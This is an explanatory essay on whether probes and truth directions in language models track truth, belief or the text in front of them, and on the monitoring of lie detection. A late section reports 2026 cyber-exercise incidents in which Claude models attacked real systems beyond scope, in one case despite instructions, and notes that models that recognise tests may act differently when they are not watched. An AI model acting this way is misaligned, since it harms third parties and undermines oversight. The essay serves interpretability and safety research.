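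Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. When the researchers inserted a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers admit that these probes may only have checked whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

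That explanation does not work for a subtler experiment, in which Alice sorted texts by topic. In the examples she answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. The final text came without her opinion. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, and those probes did well on other topics. Two other methods that also used no labels mostly gave the right answer in this experiment.

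*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on simple sentences and their negations, using the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe was apparently detecting the word "not", despite the subtraction meant to remove that signal.

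A better subtraction might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no test of logical consistency can isolate truth. Let P be any property of a statement x, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as "true" does. Requiring the outputs to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some properties but leave many others. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same trouble for future methods, because a model that predicts text from the internet has good reason to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and coherent beliefs obey the same laws as knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 attempt to improve on CCS, also identifies the unstated assumption that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction will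 be knowledge.

### Truth directions trained on labels

Researchers who use statements labelled true or false have had more success. A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found one by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that directions found on one of Marks and Tegmark's sets of statements worked well on the others. Shifting activations along such a direction also made models more likely to call a false statement true, which is evidence that the models use it.

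A probe that generalises to new topics may still be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy at the last layer was 83% on those facts but 41% on their negated versions. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%. They list about a dozen properties that could have produced the good scores, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Since researchers can only label statements whose truth is fairly uncontroversial, they cannot easily find examples that separate all of these properties from truth.

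*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's result on negation and suggests that it depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found truth directions that generalised strongly across simple logical changes but less well to difficult general-knowledge questions. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But up to about layer 10, it classified almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. It handled both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, so depth can't explain their result, and the older language model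 they used is a more likely cause.

The probes performed poorly on harder statements, even in later layers. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored an AUROC of 0.57 (chance is 0.5) on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

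Defenders of truth directions also have a reason to expect them, which is that tracking what is true could be a good way to predict what people write. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Levinstein and Herrmann, despite their doubts about probes, therefore disagree with critics who say that language models cannot be sensitive to truth because they only predict words.

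*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how this could happen in a very small network. Each training sequence gives an attribute for one subject and then for another. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes, a network that ignores the first attribute should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.80. A network that uses whether the first attribute is correct can raise that probability to about 0.998 when it is and lower it to 0.01 when it isn't. The paper's network learned a direction that separated these two cases and used it to adjust its confidence.

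"Correct" here means matching the pairing that the training sequences usually contain. If most writers wrote that the Louvre is in Lyon, the same process would produce a direction that places that claim on the true side. On this argument, a capable predictor would predict better by tracking which texts are reliable, and this tracks truth to the extent that writers mostly get things right.

### Fiction, flattery and role play

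Several recent studies tested truth directions on statements that are correct in one sense but not in another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The sentence about Frodo can be called true within the story, but Frodo never existed, so a direction that groups it with the boiling point of water does not depend only on how things are in the world.

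The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please a user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies there, because they went against the user's request, so a probe should have scored close to 0 if it tracked truth alone and close to 1 if it tracked the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind, so a general direction exists. But shifting activations along the general directions slightly worsened the model's answers, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved the answers, so the model may not use the general directions to decide what to say.

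Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction can reverse within a single exchange. They fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When a prompt said it was opposite day and gave a few reversed answers, false answers moved to the factual side. The direction might just have tracked which answer the situation called for, so they refitted it on data that included correctly labelled opposite-day examples.

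They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it appeared to endorse the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Answers to general science questions stayed on the correct side of the new direction, but answers about chakras switched sides. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and only from 99% to 95% on general ones. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each part, though the right answers are more debatable there than for chakras. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and the smallest model they tested hardly changed.

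Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They tested few conversations, and they read the activations after an answer was already in place, so they could not check whether the direction influenced it. The result is still a serious problem for monitoring a chatbot by watching for states on the "false" side, because long, strange conversations are where a warning would be most useful.

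### Truth, belief and what the text presents

A so-called truth direction might track what is true, what the model treats as true, or what the current text presents as true. These coincide on most test sentences. To separate them, suppose again that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, nobody has retrained the model, and a user has pasted in a novel in which the capital is Gdańsk.

| Capital of Poland | True | Model treats it as true | Text presents it as true |
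|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | Yes | No | No |
| Warsaw | No | Yes | No |
| Gdańsk | No | No | Yes |

Many such sets of three, on different subjects, would show which column a direction follows. But the move would leave the activations unchanged, so no direction could follow the resulting change in the first column.

For lasting facts, researchers would need statements that the model gets wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* predicts that researchers will rarely have strong grounds for suspecting that a highly capable model has false beliefs. If a direction matched the facts where the model's answers were wrong, the activations would contain correct information that the model had not used in its answers. Researchers could recognise this only if they already knew the facts, so it would not help with questions that nobody can yet answer.

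Schouten and colleagues tested whether models rely on their own view of a premise or accept what the text says about it. They gave models a school science question, a true premise that supported the answer, and a statement that the premise was correct or incorrect. If a model relies on its own view, the answer's probability should be the same in both cases. If it accepts whatever the text asserts, calling the premise incorrect should remove the support. For one probe on Llama-2, the average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.92 when the text called the premise correct and 0.60 when it called it incorrect. The reading mostly followed the text but slightly reflected the model's own view. Unrelated premises also changed many of the readings, which neither explanation predicts.

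Even a state that survives this test may not be a belief. Chalmers points out that a system can represent the same proposition as something it believes or as something it merely supposes, as in the "if" part of a conditional. One way to tell the difference is to see how the state responds to evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered activations so that a model gave a particular estimate of how often a coin lands heads. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses erased the change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. The same estimate should have been much harder to change if it had been based on a long record of tosses.

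*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that held hidden beliefs and asserted the opposite. The models' written reasoning confirmed what they believed. Detectors that read activations had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on these 13 models. A judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

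## Which outside checks settle what a state refers to

Researchers could test truth directions only on statements whose truth they already knew from sources outside the model. An outside check is any test of a claimed referent that uses facts known from such sources. There are several kinds, and the right one depends on which rival interpretation a researcher wants to exclude.

If a probe can read an island's longitude from a language model's activations, those activations might stand for the island's actual location, the location people have written down for it, or the words that tend to appear near its name. They might also stand for another island with the same name.

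| Check | What changes | What stays the same | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing readings with recorded facts | The island in question | The network | Interpretations that predict the wrong longitudes |
| Changing only the text | The prompt | The network and the world | A fixed response to the island's name |
| Changing only the world | The island | The network and the prompt | Nothing, because the activations stay the same |
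| Tracing the state to training examples | The documents used in training | The training settings | Islands that the influential documents are not about |
| Planting facts | One fact in the training documents | The other documents and the settings | A reading that comes from elsewhere in the training text |
| Transfer to new tasks | The task | The trained model that researchers start from | Rules that work only for the original task |
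| Observing behaviour | The situation, the evidence and the stakes | The weights | A belief, if the model only goes along with the claim for the task |

### Changing the world and changing the text

The simplest check compares the probe's readings with longitudes that surveyors have measured. If the two agree for a thousand islands, the state very likely stands for longitude or something related to it. But the comparison barely distinguishes a state that tracks where the islands are from one that tracks what people have written about where they are. If people have written the correct longitude for 990 of the thousand islands, a state that follows the writing perfectly will match the survey 99% of the time.

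Only the other ten islands could separate the two interpretations, and even they may not. If the state matches the survey where all the writing is wrong, it can't be just a copy of what people wrote. Perhaps the network combined sailing times and sunrise times from other documents. But if the state matches the writing, both interpretations remain open. The survey also has to be independent of the training text. If the researcher takes her figures from an encyclopedia that was in the training data, its errors will appear on both sides of the comparison and look like agreement.

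She can also change the text without changing the world, as in the test with the invented town of Velmont. If she adds a false report that the island lies farther east and the reading moves east, the state responds to what the passage asserts. She would learn nothing from changing only the world, because the world affects a trained model's activations only through its input.

To find out whether the state depends on the island at all, the researcher would have to let both the world and the text change. Suppose an eruption moves the island's eastern coast, people write about it, and a model trained on the new writing gives a different reading from the old model. The state then depends on the coast through what people wrote. If nobody had noticed the eruption, both models would have given the old reading.

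### Going back to the training data

A researcher with access to the training data can ask which documents produced a state. Let D be the training data and a(D) the reading after training on it. The influence of a document d is

a(D) − a(D without d),

with the same settings and random starting values in both runs. Training a large model again for every document would cost far too much, so researchers usually rely on approximations called influence functions. There is another difficulty. If 500 documents give the island's longitude, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has an influence close to zero even though together they produced the reading. She would have to remove them as a group.

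Tracing is particularly useful for names that several things share. Christmas Island is an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, but Kiritimati in the Pacific used to have the same name in English. If the influential documents are about the Australian territory, the state probably stands for that island. Tracing is also the only check in the table that bears on Twin Earth. The documents there match ours letter for letter, so the researcher has to use records of how the documents were collected to find out where their authors lived.

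A researcher can also change a fact in the training documents and check whether the model's internal state changes with it. She might train two models on the same documents, except that those about one island place it at 30° east for the first model and 32° east for the second. If the longitudes she reads from the two models' states differ by two degrees, the state takes the longitude from those documents. She doesn't need to find islands that people have written about wrongly, as she would with a survey, because she creates the error herself.

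However, planting facts works equally well for islands that don't exist. The invented Oxford study left traces in a model's activations much as a real one might have. A planted fact can therefore show which documents a state depends on, but not whether those documents describe anything real. The planted documents may also be unrepresentative, since a model normally learns about a real island from many passing mentions rather than from texts written for an experiment.

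### Carrying a world model over to new tasks

Someone who understands how planets move can predict where Mars will be tomorrow, and can also work out the forces on it or what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Vafa and colleagues' *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test based on this idea for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

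The test measures a model's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn when the data leave several possibilities open. Let s(x) be the state that a supposed world model assigns to an input x. For planets, s(x) would include their positions and velocities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a small artificial dataset whose answers depend only on s(x).
2. Fit the foundation model to it.
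3. Record the adapted model's answers for inputs that were not in the dataset.
4. Repeat this with many datasets, and compare the functions the model learns with those the world model allows.

A function that respects the world model gives the same output for any two inputs that correspond to the same state. In Othello, for example, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A researcher could adapt a game-playing network to say whether the left half of the board has more black discs than the right. If the network has learned the board, it should tend to give the same answer for both sequences. If it has learned only which moves are legal, it may give the same answer for different boards that allow the same moves. Probing the original network did not settle which of these it had learned, but this test could help.

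A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network might represent the board well even if adaptation on a small dataset did not use that representation. Adaptation also changes the weights, so the test measures what a model learns easily, not what a particular activation stands for. Even a success would not show which planets the model represents, since another solar system with the same masses and orbits would obey the same equations.

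### Why behaviour matters

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers also have to observe what a model does across a wide range of situations. They mainly ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals would not settle this.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan every question accordingly, while privately doubting it. Friedman and Duede consider four conditions that other philosophers have proposed for a belief in a language model. The state should generally be accurate, fit with the model's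 other states, occur across many topics and guide the output. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptance can meet many of these conditions.

A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher therefore has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse for this, and that it is unclear what labelled examples would train a probe to distinguish the two.

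Friedman and Duede may underrate probes a little, since a researcher can apply one in many contexts. Lampinen and colleagues did this when they followed a factuality direction through long conversations. But the researcher would still need to know how the model acted in those contexts, because its actions are part of what distinguishes a belief from a claim it merely goes along with. Friedman and Duede want to combine internal tools with tests of behaviour.

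### When the targets turned out to be real

Several accidents in 2026 tested these questions in practice. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the internet open, and in four incidents the models got into real systems.

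The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July, although its testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project but did no real-world harm.

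Whether a target was real depended on where the network connection led. If it had led to a perfect copy of the internet, the model would have been attacking a simulation, but it would have received the same text and had the same activations. So nobody could tell from the activations whether the target was real, but an engineer could find out by checking the network's configuration.

Inspection could still help show whether a model treated its target as real. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In the incident that worried it most, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of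 it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations into sentences. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the sentences suggested that something was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive, partly because the tool can produce false descriptions. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description mentioned a "real" checkout page that had loaded. This could mean that the page belonged to an actual business, or only that it had loaded without an error, which can also happen in a simulation.

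Editing the evidence gave clearer results. When researchers added signs at one point in the transcript that a system was genuine, the model said the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. It gave up its original route only when researchers stated outright in the text that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

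Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found an even wider gap when they recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used to continue its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

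By Friedman and Duede's standard, this looks more like acceptance than belief, since the evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions. Alternatively, the model may have represented the target as real all along, with little effect on its choices while it was busy with the task. If researchers used a probe to find a state that predicted the model's answers about whether the target was real, they could check whether the same state was present during the attack, which behaviour alone cannot show.

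Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and in four runs it attacked the real one. When researchers questioned it at various points, it said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had permission to access the company's system in 75%. Kripke's Pierre had two names for one city, whereas this model treated two companies as one. The researchers then tested which of its two assumptions mattered:

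| Text added to the transcript | Replays in which the model went on to use the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behavior depended on whether it treated access as permitted, and further evidence that the company was real hardly affected it. But the researchers needed facts about the companies to learn which one owned the site.

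Anthropic also searched the training data for the source of Mythos 5's behaviour but found no single cause. In about 0.025% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its environment was simulated. This is another case of Fodor's disjunction problem. A state meaning "this is a simulation" and one meaning "this is an exercise" would both have been active in those episodes, so the episodes could not have favoured one over the other. The misconfigured test was an exercise but not a simulation, so it would have distinguished the two states.

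Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. Researchers can't safely repeat the incidents on the real internet, so they use simulations, where a model is correct to call its target simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their recreation of the incident because it recognised the simulation so often. In a larger set of invented exercises, it said in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in these exercises but suspected an alignment test more often, so they may show less restraint in situations they take to be real.

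### Human labels and missing facts

With these checks, an interpreter can do much more than Perry's investigator, but she can describe a referent only in concepts she has and check it only against facts somebody has established.

Her concepts may not match the model's. The linear probes for Othello did badly until researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and Friedman and Duede see this as a warning against projecting human categories onto a network. The better labels were at least easy to express. Suppose instead that a state measures a = x + y, where x is how formal a text is and y is how old its author is, and that x and y are unrelated and vary equally. A probe that predicts formality from this state would account for half of the variation:

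R² = var(x) / (var(x) + var(y)) = 0.5.

A researcher might conclude that the network represents formality imprecisely, when in fact it represents something else precisely, for which nobody has a word.

Perry's distinction between two propositions also applies here. People can describe every referent that interpreters have confirmed, but this follows from how interpreters confirm referents. It does not show that people can describe everything a model's states refer to.

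Outside checks face a more serious obstacle when the people checking don't know the facts. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The system's internal states might register the theft even though the owners can see nothing wrong.

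The owners could train a second model, a reporter, that uses the system's activations to answer questions, and reward it for answers they judge to be correct. One possible reporter says whether the diamond is there, while another says whether a person watching the camera would think so. Both give the same answers whenever the owners judge correctly, and when a trick fools the owners, the owners reward the wrong answer. They could also plant facts by staging thefts, and reward the reporter for detecting the thefts. This would exclude a reporter that relies entirely on the camera, but not one that detects only the tricks the owners know about.

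One reply is that all science has these limits. Scientists can't check a measurement against a fact nobody knows, yet they have made progress. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to find the most reliable kind of thermometer, but he could measure temperature only with thermometers. He therefore tested whether instruments of the same kind agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass did not, while air thermometers agreed much better. Interpretability researchers can similarly compare probes, interventions and behaviour, and trust a claim more when methods with different weaknesses support it.

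The reply is right that uncertainty is no reason to give up on finding referents. But Regnault's thermometers had not been adjusted to give readings he would approve of, whereas developers train models partly on human approval, and the vault's owners would train their reporters the same way. Ten reporters that had all learned to predict what people would think could agree that the diamond was still in the vault after it was gone.
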